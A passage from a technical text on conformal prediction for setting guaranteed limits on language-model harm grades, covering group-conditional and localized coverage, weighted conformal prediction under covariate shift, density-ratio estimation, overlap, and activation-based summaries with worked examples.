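$$E\Big[f(X_{n+1})\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y_{n+1}\in C(X_{n+1})\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]=0$$

for every function $f$, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if not. The function $f$ sets how much each input counts. If $f$ is 1 everywhere, the equation describes marginal coverage. If $f$ is 1 for B prompts and 0 for the rest, it describes coverage on B prompts, and if $f$ is a smooth bump around some chosen prompt, it describes coverage near that prompt. No useful method can satisfy the equation for every $f$, but one can satisfy it for all weighted sums of a short list of functions.

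The method fits a limit $g(x)$ that varies with the input and is a weighted sum of the functions on the list. If the list has one function for Spanish prompts and another for medical prompts, the limit for a Spanish medical prompt is a Spanish term plus a medical term.

1. Guess a score for the new input and add it to the calibration scores.
2. Find the $g$ with the lowest total penalty. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which a score exceeds $g$, and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short.
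3. Accept the guess if it is no higher than $g$ at the new input.
4. Repeat for other guesses. The prediction set contains every outcome whose score the procedure accepts.

At the best $g$, a small change in the direction of any $f$ on the list cannot lower the penalty. The two kinds of penalty must therefore balance, and they balance when the scores above $g$ make up 5 per cent of the total, counting each input by its weight $f$. The new input entered the fit on the same terms as the tests, so by exchangeability the balance also holds for it on average. (Scores that equal $g$ complicate the proof slightly, and a randomized version of the method removes the complication.)

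For a list $\mathcal G$ of groups, the coverage in each group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if the scores are continuous, at most

$$1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal G|}{(n+1)\,P(X_{n+1}\in G)}.$$

The last term measures how over-cautious the limit might be. With 10 groups, 999 tests and a group that receives 5 per cent of the traffic, the term is 20 percentage points, so the limit for that group could be the top of the scale. With 9,999 tests, it is 2 points. If the list has more functions than there are tests, $g$ can pass through every score and the method cannot rule out any score.

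In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, an ordinary regression that left the new input out of the fit had clearly too little coverage when there was one function for every 10 or 20 tests, while their method, which includes it, stayed close to the target. They also allow infinite lists, such as all smooth reweightings of a certain kind, by adding a penalty for complicated limits. Coverage then departs from $1-\alpha$, but they can estimate by how much for each reweighting.

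When Cherian and colleagues applied this approach to the biographies, grouped by page views, the error rate matched the target in every group. The filter now kept more claims about people with often-viewed pages and fewer about obscure people.

These guarantees hold on average over calibration sets. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives a high-probability bound on a group's coverage error for a single calibration set, and allows groups that depend on the outcome. The main term of the bound grows with the square root of the number of groups and is inversely proportional to the group's share of the traffic, so it is twice as large for a group half as common.

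### Why a ball around the new input is not a fixed group

The proof for calibrating each group separately no longer works if we replace the list of groups with whichever tests lie within some distance of the new prompt. In a group fixed in advance, the new input may turn up anywhere, just as the tests may. But a ball drawn around the new input always has that input at its centre, so the input is not exchangeable with the tests around it.

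The failure can be severe. Suppose half of the traffic is one stock question, which the model always answers harmlessly (grade 0), and the other half is one-off variations on it, which the model always answers harmfully (grade 1). Each variation lies close to the stock question but far from the other variations. This is impossible on a line but easy with vectors of many entries. A tester has 1,000 random results and draws a ball around a new variation. The ball contains about 500 tests, all of the stock question and all graded 0. The tester therefore sets the limit at 0 and is wrong about every variation, so the coverage is about 50 per cent instead of 95.

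If the tester had fixed a ball around the stock question before seeing the new prompt, it would have contained the variations too. Half of the tests in it would have had grade 1, and the limit would correctly have been 1. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives this type of local guarantee for new inputs scattered around a centre that the user picks in advance. To get the guarantee around a different centre, the user has to recompute the limits for all inputs.

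### Localized conformal prediction

Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, found a way to centre the calibration on the new input and still keep the marginal guarantee. The method uses a *kernel* $H$, a function that is large for inputs close together and small for inputs far apart. A box kernel is 1 within a distance $h$ and 0 beyond it. A Gaussian kernel falls off smoothly, as $e^{-\text{distance}^2/2h^2}$. If $v_i$ is the value of $H$ for point $i$ and the new input, test $i$ gets the weight

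$$w_i=\frac{v_i}{v_1+v_2+\cdots+v_{n+1}}.$$

The simplest approach sets the limit at the lowest score where the tests with that score or lower have a total weight of at least $1-\alpha$. The new input also has a weight, which counts as if its score were infinite. This approach is like the ball method, except that the weights fall gradually with distance instead of dropping to zero at the ball's edge, and it has the same flaw. Hore and Barber (2023), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, note Guan's proof that this approach's marginal coverage can be arbitrarily high or low.

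Guan's correction changes the level used to set the limit. Hore and Barber give an equivalent description that shows more clearly why this works. The tester guesses a grade for the new output, then calculates for every point, new or tested, the weighted share of its neighbours with lower grades. A share near 1 means the outcome is bad compared with its neighbours'. The tester rejects the guess only if the new input's share is among the highest 5 per cent of all the shares. Because every point is now the centre of its own neighbourhood, the shares are exchangeable and the ordinary proof applies.

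In the example, a tester considers grade 1 for a new variation. Nearly all its neighbours have a lower grade, so its share is close to 1. The same is true of the 500 or so variations among the tests, so this share is not unusual and the tester accepts grade 1. The limit for the new variation correctly rises to 1, but so does the limit for the stock question, which the model has never mishandled. The correction makes the coverage right on average, but coverage still differs between inputs. Guan proves coverage near a particular input only under further assumptions about the data.

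Hore and Barber obtain a local guarantee without such assumptions by choosing the centre at random. They draw a point near the new input, using the kernel as the distribution, and then weight each test by how near it is to that point. Given this random centre, the new input is a draw from the population of inputs around it, with nearer inputs more likely. The tests weighted by the same kernel represent the same population, so the limit has coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ around every such centre, and hence overall, without any correction of the level. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) fits this method and the standard one into a common scheme, in which the user reveals part of the information in the data and works out the distribution of the data given that part.

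If the prompts in the example are vectors with many entries, the random method distinguishes the two cases. A random centre near a variation will usually be too far from the stock question for any test to count, so the limit is 1. A random centre near the stock question will usually be close enough for only the stock tests to count, so the limit is 0.

The disadvantage is that the same prompt can get a different limit each time the method is run. In the worst case in Hore and Barber's simulations, the interval's width varied by 20 to 25 per cent of its average. A developer who reran the method and kept the lowest limit would lose the guarantee. Averaging over many draws doesn't solve this, because it guarantees coverage of only $1-2\alpha$, and in practice the averaged intervals were often much too wide.

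### Choosing the width of the neighbourhood

A narrow kernel uses only the few tests that closely resemble the new prompt, while a wide kernel uses many tests and gives nearly the same limit for every prompt. With a box kernel, the random method again needs at least 19 tests within distance $h$ of its centre to support an error rate of 5 per cent. Guan's weights with a Gaussian kernel, before the correction, require the kernel values of all the tests to add up to at least 19.

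Hore and Barber's guarantee for a ball of radius $r$ shows what a wide kernel costs. With a box kernel of width $h$, coverage among new inputs that fall in the ball is at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{P(\text{outer layer of thickness }2h)}{P(\text{ball})}.$$

Near the edge of the ball, the limit depends partly on tests outside it, so the share of inputs in the outer layer is subtracted from the guarantee. If inputs are spread evenly over a ball in $d$ dimensions, this loss is $1-(1-2h/r)^d$. For a kernel one hundredth as wide as the ball, the loss is 2 percentage points in one dimension, 18 in ten dimensions and 87 in a hundred.

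Narrowing the kernel reduces the loss, but it also reduces the number of tests inside the kernel, roughly in proportion to $h^d$. In ten dimensions, halving the width leaves about one test in a thousand. The tester therefore needs either a huge number of tests or a low-dimensional description of the prompt.

Hore and Barber ran simulations with 2,000 tests, a coverage target of 90 per cent and up to 50 dimensions. They chose each kernel width so that the weighted tests carried about as much information as 50 equally weighted ones, then compared coverage in the inner and outer halves of the input distribution. Both methods met the target overall, but except in the lowest dimensions, the random method missed it by about 1 percentage point in each half and Guan's method by about 3. On measurements of 4,177 abalones (a shellfish whose age is hard to determine), the random method gave roughly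 equal coverage for males, females and infants, while Guan's method gave very uneven coverage with some of the underlying predictors.

Sparse regions were still the main difficulty in 2026. *Enhanced localized conformal prediction with imperfect auxiliary information* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) illustrates this with 100 calibration points, where a narrow kernel gives unreliable limits in thinly tested regions and a wide one misses real differences between regions. The paper's method borrows data from a related source, which for a developer might be the graded outputs of an earlier model. The borrowed data help to estimate how bad each outcome is by local standards, but the final comparison uses only the calibration tests and the new input. Marginal coverage therefore holds even if the borrowed data are misleading, whereas simply pooling the two sources can lose it.

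The measure of closeness matters as much as the width. Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026), in *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, tested Guan's method on nine image collections with 1,000 calibration images each. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors that a model computes for two images. Using this similarity directly as the kernel did not reliably make the prediction sets smaller than ordinary calibration did, and sometimes made them larger. It helped to use a steeper function of the similarity, which concentrates the weight on the closest images. With three of the four models and one standard score, this function shrank the sets on all nine collections, though often only slightly. With a different score, one model's average set for photographs of aircraft fell from 18.11 labels to 17.43. Fuchs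 and colleagues tuned the function on the calibration images themselves, which strictly speaking forfeits the guarantee. Localization hardly changed the differences in coverage between classes of image, though it might have been expected to reduce them.

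## Reweighting the tests when the mix of inputs changes

Localized methods give more weight to tests near the new prompt, but they still assume that the new prompt comes from the same traffic as the tests. Suppose the developer in the running example wins a new customer, and half of that customer's prompts, rather than a tenth, are of kind B. This is a covariate shift, so the developer can keep the old grades but has to reweight them.

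The right weight for a test is the *density ratio* of its input, which is how much more common that input is in deployment than in testing. Kind A falls from 90 per cent of prompts to 50, so each A test gets the weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. Kind B rises from 10 per cent to 50, so each B test gets the weight 5. The weights add up to 1,000, and the weighted failures reproduce the failure rate given earlier for this mix, up from 2.9 per cent:

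$$\frac{9\times 0.556+20\times 5}{1000}=10.5\%.$$

### The weighted limit

A weighted average gives the failure rate but no coverage guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas supplied one in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, with a method now called weighted conformal prediction. Let $w(x)$ be the density ratio of input $x$. Each of the $n$ tests and the new input get a share of the total weight:

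$$p_i=\frac{w(X_i)}{w(X_1)+\cdots+w(X_n)+w(X_{n+1})}.$$

1. Compute the shares $p_1,\ldots,p_{n+1}$.
2. Place the new input's share at infinity, which means treating the new output as if it had an infinitely bad score.
3. Sort the tests by score and add up their shares, starting from the lowest score.
4. Use as the limit the score at which the total first reaches $1-\alpha$. If the tests' shares never add up to that much, the limit is infinite, or the top of the scale for harm grades.

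If all the weights are equal, each share is $1/(n+1)$ and the steps reduce to ordinary split conformal prediction. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the shares, so the developer needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor.

In the running example, unweighted calibration at an error rate of 5 per cent predicted a pass for every prompt. After reweighting, the tests that passed hold only about 89.5 per cent of the weight, below the required 95 per cent, so the prediction becomes "pass or fail". The same weights can be used in the filter rule from conformal risk control. To keep released failures to 5 per cent of the new customer's prompts, a filter that lets through all nine A failures must stop at least 12 of the 20 B failures.

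The theorem guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for any score and any number of tests, provided that $w$ is the true density ratio and the distribution of outcomes for each input has not changed. To see why, suppose we know all $n+1$ data points but not which one is new. If the points were exchangeable, each would be equally likely to be new. Under covariate shift, the probability density of seeing these points with point $i$ as the new one is the density of drawing all of them in testing, multiplied by $w(X_i)$. Only $w(X_i)$ depends on $i$, so point $i$ is the new one with probability $p_i$. For example, given one A prompt and one B prompt, the B prompt is the new one with probability 5/5.556, or 90 per cent.

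The new score is therefore a random draw from the $n+1$ scores with probabilities $p_1,\ldots,p_{n+1}$, and it lies at or below their weighted $1-\alpha$ quantile with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The developer doesn't know the new score, but treating it as infinite can only raise this quantile.

Tibshirani and colleagues call data of this type *weighted exchangeable*. The definition requires that the joint density of the points factor as

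$$f(z_1,\ldots,z_m)=w_1(z_1)\cdots w_m(z_m)\;g(z_1,\ldots,z_m),$$

where $g$ takes the same value for every ordering of the points. If all the $w_i$ equal 1, the points are exchangeable. Under covariate shift, only the last one differs from 1. The points may depend on one another through $g$, and the coverage theorem still holds, although in general the shares then require a sum over all orderings of the data.

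The kernel weights from the previous section can be used in the same formula, but this proof does not hold for them, because a test's kernel weight, unlike its density ratio, depends on which point is the new one.

### How much information the weighted tests carry

The researchers tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of NASA airfoils (cross-sections of wings), each with five input variables, and aimed for 90 per cent coverage. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear model on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter and checked coverage on the remaining half. They also resampled that half so that low sound frequencies and high values of one other variable became more common.

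| Mix of inputs | Weights | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| as in calibration | none | 90.2% |
| shifted | none | 82.2% |
| shifted | true ratios | 90.8% |
| shifted | estimated ratios | 91.0% |

Weighting restored the average, but coverage varied more from trial to trial. The researchers explained the extra variation by the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted tests that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones. The usual formula is

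$$\hat n=\frac{\big(w(X_1)+\cdots+w(X_n)\big)^2}{w(X_1)^2+\cdots+w(X_n)^2}.$$

The unweighted method, run on unshifted data with only $\hat n$ calibration points, had almost the same spread of coverage as the weighted method. In the running example, the squared weights add up to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is $1000^2/2778=360$. The developer still has all 1,000 tests but has lost nearly two thirds of the information.

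A large weight on the new input is a bigger problem than a large weight on a test, because the method places the new input's share of the weight at infinity. Suppose that a rare kind of prompt makes up one in 6,000 of the tested traffic and one in 100 of the new customer's, which gives it a density ratio of 60. If 1,000 tests have a total weight of about 1,000, a new prompt of this kind takes a share of 60/1060, or 5.7 per cent. The tests' shares then add up to only 94.3 per cent. An error rate of 5 per cent requires 95 per cent, so the limit is the top of the scale. The same happens to any input with a weight above about 53. This limit is right, because 1,000 random tests would probably include no prompt of this kind.

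Coverage already varies between calibration sets when there is no shift. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, saw weighting widen the spread on four standard datasets and proved the first bound on it. With confidence $1-\delta$, the true error rate exceeds $\alpha$ by at most

$$\Big(\sqrt{2\,w_{\max}\ln(4/\delta)}+2C\Big)\sqrt{w_{\max}/n},$$

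where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible ratio and $C$ is a constant whose value nobody knows. For the running example at 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 47 percentage points even if $C$ is zero. It describes how the spread grows with the shift, but no developer could certify a limit with it.

Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, removes the constant and gives the variance of the coverage for large samples:

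$$\frac1n\Big(\alpha^2K^2+(1-2\alpha)\,E\big[w(X)\,\mathbf 1\{S>q\}\big]\Big).$$

Here $K^2$ is the average weight of a deployed input, $q$ is the limit that exactly a share $\alpha$ of deployed outputs exceed, and the expectation is over deployed inputs. In the example $K^2$ is 2.78, and 1,000/2.78 is again 360. That figure gives the correct spread only if bad scores are equally common at every weight. The standard deviation of the coverage is then 1.15 percentage points. If all the outputs above the limit come from B prompts, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, and the 1,000 tests carry only as much information as about 205 equally weighted ones. The model does much worse on kind B, so the correct figure is closer to 205 than to 360.

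Pournaderi also works out how strict the procedure must be to give 95 per cent coverage with 95 per cent confidence. Without a shift, the developer needed to run it at an error rate of about 3.9 per cent instead of 5. For the new customer, the formula gives 1.1 per cent. A normal approximation suggests that 2.5 per cent would be enough. Much of the extra strictness therefore comes from using a bound that holds for every distribution of scores.

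A cruder method, which Pournaderi credits to Park and colleagues, keeps each test with probability $w(X_i)/w_{\max}$. In the example this retains all 100 B tests and about 100 of the 900 A tests, which together form an ordinary sample from the new mix. The developer can then apply the unweighted procedure, which here does about as well as weighting. Because the selection is random, two developers with the same data will get different limits. A rare group with a high ratio also forces the developer to discard nearly all the tests. If a group grows from 0.05 per cent of prompts to 1 per cent, its ratio is 20, and the method keeps about 5 per cent of the tests. Since the group makes up only 1 per cent of deployed prompts, the developer could instead ignore its extra weight and run the procedure at 4 per cent rather than 5.

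### Why a frozen model satisfies the assumption

In medicine or economics, covariate shift is an empirical assumption that may be false. Two patients with identical records can respond differently to a drug because of a factor the records leave out, and that factor may be more common in one hospital than in another.

If a language model's weights and settings are fixed, its output depends only on the input and random sampling. If the grader also stays the same, each input has one fixed distribution of grades. A new customer may change the mix of prompts but not the distribution of grades for a given prompt, so covariate shift holds by construction.

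For the argument to hold, the input must cover everything the model receives, including earlier turns of the conversation and any retrieved documents. If the model can read live web pages, their contents are also part of the input, and the same user message may produce a different distribution of outputs when those pages change. If a provider compresses the model without announcing it, the compressed version counts as a different model.

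The argument can also fail when the weights use only a summary of the input. The weights 0.556 and 5 depend only on a prompt's kind. They are correct if the new customer's B prompts resemble the old ones in every way that affects the outcome. If the new B prompts are longer, or ask for more dangerous things, their failure rate may no longer be 20 per cent, even though the model responds to each prompt as before. For a summary to be enough, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* requires the distribution of full inputs with a given summary to be the same in testing and deployment. The ratio for the summaries then equals the ratio for the full inputs.

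If the developer uses the full input, the assumption about outcomes is certain, but the ratio is very hard to obtain. Sorting prompts into just two kinds lets the developer work out the ratio in a minute, but makes the assumption about outcomes a guess again.

### Estimating the density ratio

Sometimes the developer knows the ratio because they chose the test mix. A red team might draw each test prompt from kind A or kind B with equal probability to see more failures, even though B prompts make up only a tenth of the traffic. The weights are then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for B. *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (Lei and Candès, 2020) makes the same point about randomized trials. The researchers set each patient's chance of treatment, so the weights follow from the design and coverage holds exactly in samples of any size.

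Otherwise the developer must estimate the ratio, which requires deployed prompts but no grades for them. The standard way is to train a classifier to tell tested prompts from deployed ones. If it gives prompt $x$ the probability $\hat p(x)$ of being a deployed prompt, the estimated weight is the odds,

$$\hat w(x)=\frac{\hat p(x)}{1-\hat p(x)}.$$

With 1,000 tested prompts and 1,000 deployed prompts from the new customer, there are 900 tested and 500 deployed A prompts. A classifier whose only input is the prompt's kind will therefore estimate the odds that an A prompt is deployed as 500 to 900, or 0.556. For B prompts, the odds are 500 to 100, or 5. Doubling the number of deployed prompts doubles both odds, so each test's share of the total weight stays the same. The classifier should be trained on prompts outside the calibration set, or its errors will depend on the tests it weights.

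Lei and Candès bound the damage from a wrong estimate. If both weight functions have an average of 1 over tested inputs, coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\tfrac12\,E\big|\hat w(X)-w(X)\big|,$$

with the expectation over tested inputs. Suppose the developer believes that 45 per cent of the new customer's prompts are of kind B when the true figure is 50. The estimated weights are 0.611 and 4.5, and the guaranteed coverage falls from 95 to 90 per cent.

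The actual loss is usually smaller than the bound above. If only B prompts ever exceed the limit, the mistake raises the error rate from 5 to about 5.6 per cent. Pournaderi proves that an error in the weights causes a loss only to the extent that the error is related to the scores, and in one simulation the loss was a tenth of a similar bound. But developers who want a guarantee cannot use this result, because they know neither the true weights nor how those weights relate to the scores.

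A well-chosen score also makes the limit less dependent on the weights. Suppose a tool forecasts, for each prompt, the harm grade that only 5 per cent of outputs will exceed, and the score is the actual grade minus this forecast. If the forecasts are accurate, about 5 per cent of scores are above zero for every kind of prompt, so any weights will give a limit near zero. Lei and Candès prove a similar property, called *double robustness*, in which coverage approaches the target as the data grow if either the weights or the forecasts become accurate.

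### Overlap, and why it is demanding

Reweighting requires *overlap*, meaning that every input possible in deployment was also possible in testing. Better estimates of the weights can't make up for inputs that testing could never have produced. For example, a developer who tests with web search off and deploys with it on lacks overlap, because no test input could have included search results.

Lei and Candès observe that the theorem still holds without overlap if the developer knows the true weights. An untestable input has an infinite ratio, so its share is 1 and its limit is the top of the scale, which always holds. Estimated weights, however, are nearly always finite. If 3 per cent of deployed prompts lie outside the tested range and receive ordinary weights, the limit may fail on every one of them, and coverage could drop from 95 to about 92 per cent. Flexible classifiers sometimes return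 an infinite weight. In the airfoil experiment, one classifier assigned a probability of 1 to an input coming from the shifted data in about 2 per cent of cases, and the researchers restricted its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to keep the program running.

Overlap is harder to satisfy when inputs are described in more detail. Suppose that prompts have many independent yes-or-no features, each present in 45 per cent of tested prompts and 55 per cent of deployed ones. The ratios for the features multiply, so these small differences compound. With one feature, 1,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 960. With 10 features it is about 670, with 50 it is 138, and with 100 it is 19.

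*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in medical and social research, where investigators compare treated people with untreated ones. Investigators like to record many variables because they are then less likely to have missed something that affects the outcome. But more variables also make it easier to predict who received the treatment, and if the prediction is perfect, the treated and untreated groups don't overlap at all. A developer faces the same dilemma when choosing between a full input and a summary of it.

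Their results concern *strict overlap*, which sets a fixed limit on how much more common any input can be in one group than in the other. If that limit is a factor of 19 and there are 4,096 uncorrelated features, the two groups' means for a feature can differ by at most about 0.06 standard deviations, on average across features. This restriction doesn't apply to strongly correlated features, because thousands of them may amount to only a few distinct facts about the prompt. Overlap is also easier to achieve if the groups differ only through some simple summary of the input, since overlap in the summary is then sufficient.

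D'Amour and colleagues also prove that strict overlap limits how well any classifier can tell the two groups apart, so a developer can check for overlap by training a classifier to separate them. Suppose it sorts an equal mixture of tested and deployed prompts with 99 per cent accuracy on fresh examples. The prompts it labels "deployed" must include at least 98 per cent of the deployed ones and at most 2 per cent of the tested ones. Even with perfect weights, almost everything the developer can infer about deployment comes from at most about 20 of the 1,000 tests. Low accuracy is less conclusive, because a better classifier might still tell the groups apart.

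### Fitting the limit without the ratio

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating the density ratio input by input. They build on the balance equation of Gibbs and colleagues, in which a function $f$ sets how much each input counts. If $f$ is the density ratio, satisfying the equation means that coverage in deployment is exactly $1-\alpha$. A limit that satisfies the equation for every weighted sum of a list of features therefore has the right coverage after any shift whose density ratio is one of these sums, even if we don't know which one.

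With thousands of features and few tests, however, a fitted limit can pass through every score. Joshi and colleagues add a term that pulls the limit $h$, multiplied by a constant $c$, towards the density ratio. The squared distance between them is

$$E_{\text{test}}\big[(c\,h-w)^2\big]=c^2\,E_{\text{test}}[h^2]-2c\,E_{\text{deploy}}[h]+\text{constant}.$$

The part that depends on $h$ no longer contains the unknown ratio, because averaging $w\,h$ over tested inputs is the same as averaging $h$ over deployed ones. The developer can estimate both remaining averages from ungraded prompts. The method picks $h$ and $c$ to minimize the usual penalty for scores above and below the limit plus $\lambda$ times this distance. With unlimited data and a ratio that is a weighted sum of the features, coverage in deployment is $1-\alpha+2\lambda c\,E_{\text{test}}[(c\,h-w)^2]$, so when $c$ is positive, the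 distance term cannot push coverage below $1-\alpha$.

They tested the method on microscope images of cells from 51 laboratory experiments, which differ in lighting and in the appearance of the cells. The task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. Each of 14 experiments that the image model had not seen in training served in turn as the deployment data, with a coverage target of 90 per cent. Unweighted calibration missed the target by an average of 5.36 percentage points. Weighted conformal prediction, with weights from a classifier on the image model's activations, missed by 4.03 points. The new method missed by 1.56 points, with prediction sets of similar size.

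With finite data, the improved method's proven coverage falls short of $1-\alpha$ by several error terms. Some shrink as the data grow, but one measures how far the true ratio is from any weighted sum of the features, and the developer cannot calculate it. The method seems better than plain weighting for complicated inputs, but a developer who uses it can no longer quote an exact error rate. Any method that learns the shift from a sample of past traffic fails if somebody starts choosing prompts to beat the limit.

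### When outcomes for the same input may change

The frozen-model argument no longer holds if the provider updates the model, tools return new content, or the weights rest on a coarse summary. As a fallback, *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) proposes reweighting for the observed change in inputs and then making a worst-case allowance for the change in outcomes, which can't be measured from ungraded data.

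The allowance can be stated in terms of *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that the old and new distributions of outcomes for each input are at most $\rho$ apart on average over deployed inputs. The overall chance of exceeding a given limit then rises by at most $\rho$, so running weighted conformal prediction at the error rate $\alpha-\rho$ restores the guarantee. For example, a new version of the model that behaves differently on 2 per cent of deployed prompts, and identically on the rest, lowers coverage by at most 2 percentage points, however bad the new behaviour is. If $\rho$ is at least $\alpha$, the limit must be set at the top of the scale to keep the guarantee.

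In their experiments, Ai and Ren use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each outcome has become. If it is at most $\rho$ for every input, the stricter error rate $\alpha'$ is the solution below $\alpha$ of

$$(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha'}+\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\alpha'}=\rho.$$

For an error rate of 5 per cent, an allowance of 0.01 lowers $\alpha'$ to 2.5 per cent, and an allowance of 0.05 lowers it to 0.8 per cent. In the running example, a new B prompt takes a share of 0.5 per cent at infinity. With the larger allowance, the limit for that prompt is therefore at least the worst harm grade of any B test.

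Ai and Ren simulated data with 50 input variables, shifted two of them, and made large prediction errors 1.59 times as common, a divergence of 0.01. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both had coverage below the 90 per cent target. When the divergence allowed for was set to its true value, the coverage of their own method was almost exactly 90 per cent. An earlier method by Cauchois and colleagues guards against the worst change in inputs and outcomes together, and it often returned intervals of infinite length.

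To choose $\rho$, Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a small graded sample of deployed inputs. If there is no such sample, they suggest reporting the limit for several values of $\rho$ and letting the user decide how much change to guard against. A developer who has only updated the model can do better by running the stored test prompts through the new version and grading the outputs again. This removes the change in outcomes, so the limit doesn't have to allow for it, and the weights stay the same.

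## Using activations to compute the weights

In the running example, the developer can easily sort prompts into kinds A and B and compute the density ratio. Real traffic rarely divides so clearly, and estimating the ratio on full prompts is infeasible because they have far too many features. Activations are a possible compromise. The model computes its answer from them, so they may capture the differences between prompts that affect its behaviour. A developer would normally keep only an *activation summary*, a fixed-length vector such as one layer's activations at the last token or an average over tokens.

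One way to turn these vectors into weights is to train a classifier to distinguish the vectors of tested prompts from those of deployed prompts, and use its odds as the density ratio. The other is to measure the distance from each tested prompt's vector to the new prompt's, and use a kernel that gives closer tests more weight.

Both methods give more weight to tests that resemble deployment, but similarity to a prompt is different from a density ratio. Suppose the new customer, half of whose prompts are of kind B, sends an A prompt. The density ratio gives each A test a weight of 0.556 and each B test a weight of 5, whichever prompt arrives, because it compares two populations. A narrow kernel compares individual prompts, so it gives the A tests weights near 1 and the B tests weights near 0, and does the reverse when a B prompt arrives. If the mix of prompts has not changed, the ratio is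 1 for every test, while the kernel still gives more weight to tests near the prompt. The two need separate proofs because the ratio is meant to give coverage on average over the new mix, and the kernel is meant to give coverage near one prompt.

### What a summary has to preserve

Let $Z=h(X)$ be the summary of prompt $X$, and let $r(z)$ be the density ratio of summaries. Weighting by $r$ is valid if the score has the same distribution in testing and deployment among prompts with the same summary.

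The proof is short. Write $k(s\mid z)$ for the shared distribution of scores, and $p(z)$ and $q(z)$ for the densities of summaries in testing and deployment. Then

$$\frac{\text{density of }(z,s)\text{ in deployment}}{\text{density of }(z,s)\text{ in testing}}=\frac{q(z)\,k(s\mid z)}{p(z)\,k(s\mid z)}=r(z).$$

The pairs of summaries and scores therefore also satisfy covariate shift, with the summary as the input. The theorem for weighted conformal prediction applies to them, so the new score is at or below the weighted limit with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

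A frozen model responds to a given prompt with the same distribution of outputs every time, but many prompts can share a summary, and $k(s\mid z)$ averages over all of them. This average stays the same if the mix of prompts behind each summary doesn't change, or if all the prompts behind a summary lead to the same distribution of scores, since the mix then doesn't matter. Activations are attractive as summaries because they might meet the second condition, which a label such as "kind B" almost certainly fails.

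Suppose the summary merges two kinds of prompt, B1 and B2, into kind B. The model fails on 2 per cent of B1 prompts and 38 per cent of B2 prompts. The 100 B tests contain 50 of each, but all of the new customer's B prompts are B2.

| Kind | Tests | Failures | Share of new traffic | Weight from the merged summary | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 9 | 50% | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| B1 | 50 | 1 | 0% | 5 | 0 |
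| B2 | 50 | 19 | 50% | 5 | 10 |

With the merged summary, the weighted failure rate is 10.5 per cent. The true rate is

$$0.5\times 1\%+0.5\times 38\%=19.5\%.$$

A filter set with these weights also releases too many failures. To keep released failures to 5 per cent, it may let through 8 of the 20 B failures. If it catches failures equally well in B1 and B2, about 8 per cent of the new customer's prompts will lead to released failures.

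The developer has estimated the ratio of summaries perfectly, so collecting more ungraded prompts will not help. The effective sample size is still 360, but the correct weights would give only 189, so the coarse summary also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The developer can check for this problem without grades by comparing the weighted tests with the deployed prompts on a feature outside the summary, such as length or language. If B2 prompts are longer than B1 prompts, the weighted tests will be shorter on average than the deployed prompts. Such a difference is only a warning, because the feature may not affect the outcome.

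The activations at every layer and token would together satisfy the condition. They determine the distribution of the model's outputs, and they also identify the prompt that the grader sees, because they include a vector for each token. But a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer for each token computes about 131 million numbers for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Their density ratio equals that of the full prompts, so it is just as impossible to estimate. A single layer at the last token has only 4,096 numbers, but we would again have to assume that the condition holds. Even the final layer at the last token determines only the next token's probabilities, because the rest of the answer also depends on what the model has stored about earlier tokens.

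### When the classifier misses the shift

Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, use Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, to show that a good summary is not enough if the classifier can't use it. Their method multiplies each test's density ratio by a random number, computes the weighted error rate, and repeats this many times. It then picks a limit that keeps the error rate below the target in 95 per cent of the repetitions, so that at most one calibration set in 20 should miss the target.

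In one experiment, images that confuse the image model were more common in deployment than in testing, and the target error rate was 10 per cent. When the classifier that estimates the ratio received the model's ten class probabilities and uncertainty measures computed from them, such as entropy, 6.5 per cent of 400 trials missed the target. When it received only the probabilities, 28 per cent did. The uncertainty measures add no information to the probabilities, but the classifier was a logistic regression and could not compute them itself. Without these measures, its weights moved closer to 1, and the effective sample size was about 80 per cent of the number of tests. No diagnostic for poor overlap detected the problem, because weights close to 1 also occur when the shift is mild.

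Weights computed from a network's embeddings did better on a natural shift. Lou and Luo estimated ratios from satellite-image embeddings (vectors that a network computes to represent its input) and used them to predict wealth in nine countries that the calibration data left out. Their method missed the target in 1.6 per cent of the 747 random splits that passed a check for overlap. The same method without weights missed it in 29 per cent, and an ordinary weighted rule, which controls the error rate only on average, missed it in 18.7 per cent.

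Their error bound has a separate term for changes in the outcomes at a given input, and nobody can estimate that term from ungraded data. In the example with B1 and B2, the term accounts for the whole error of 9 percentage points.

### Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction

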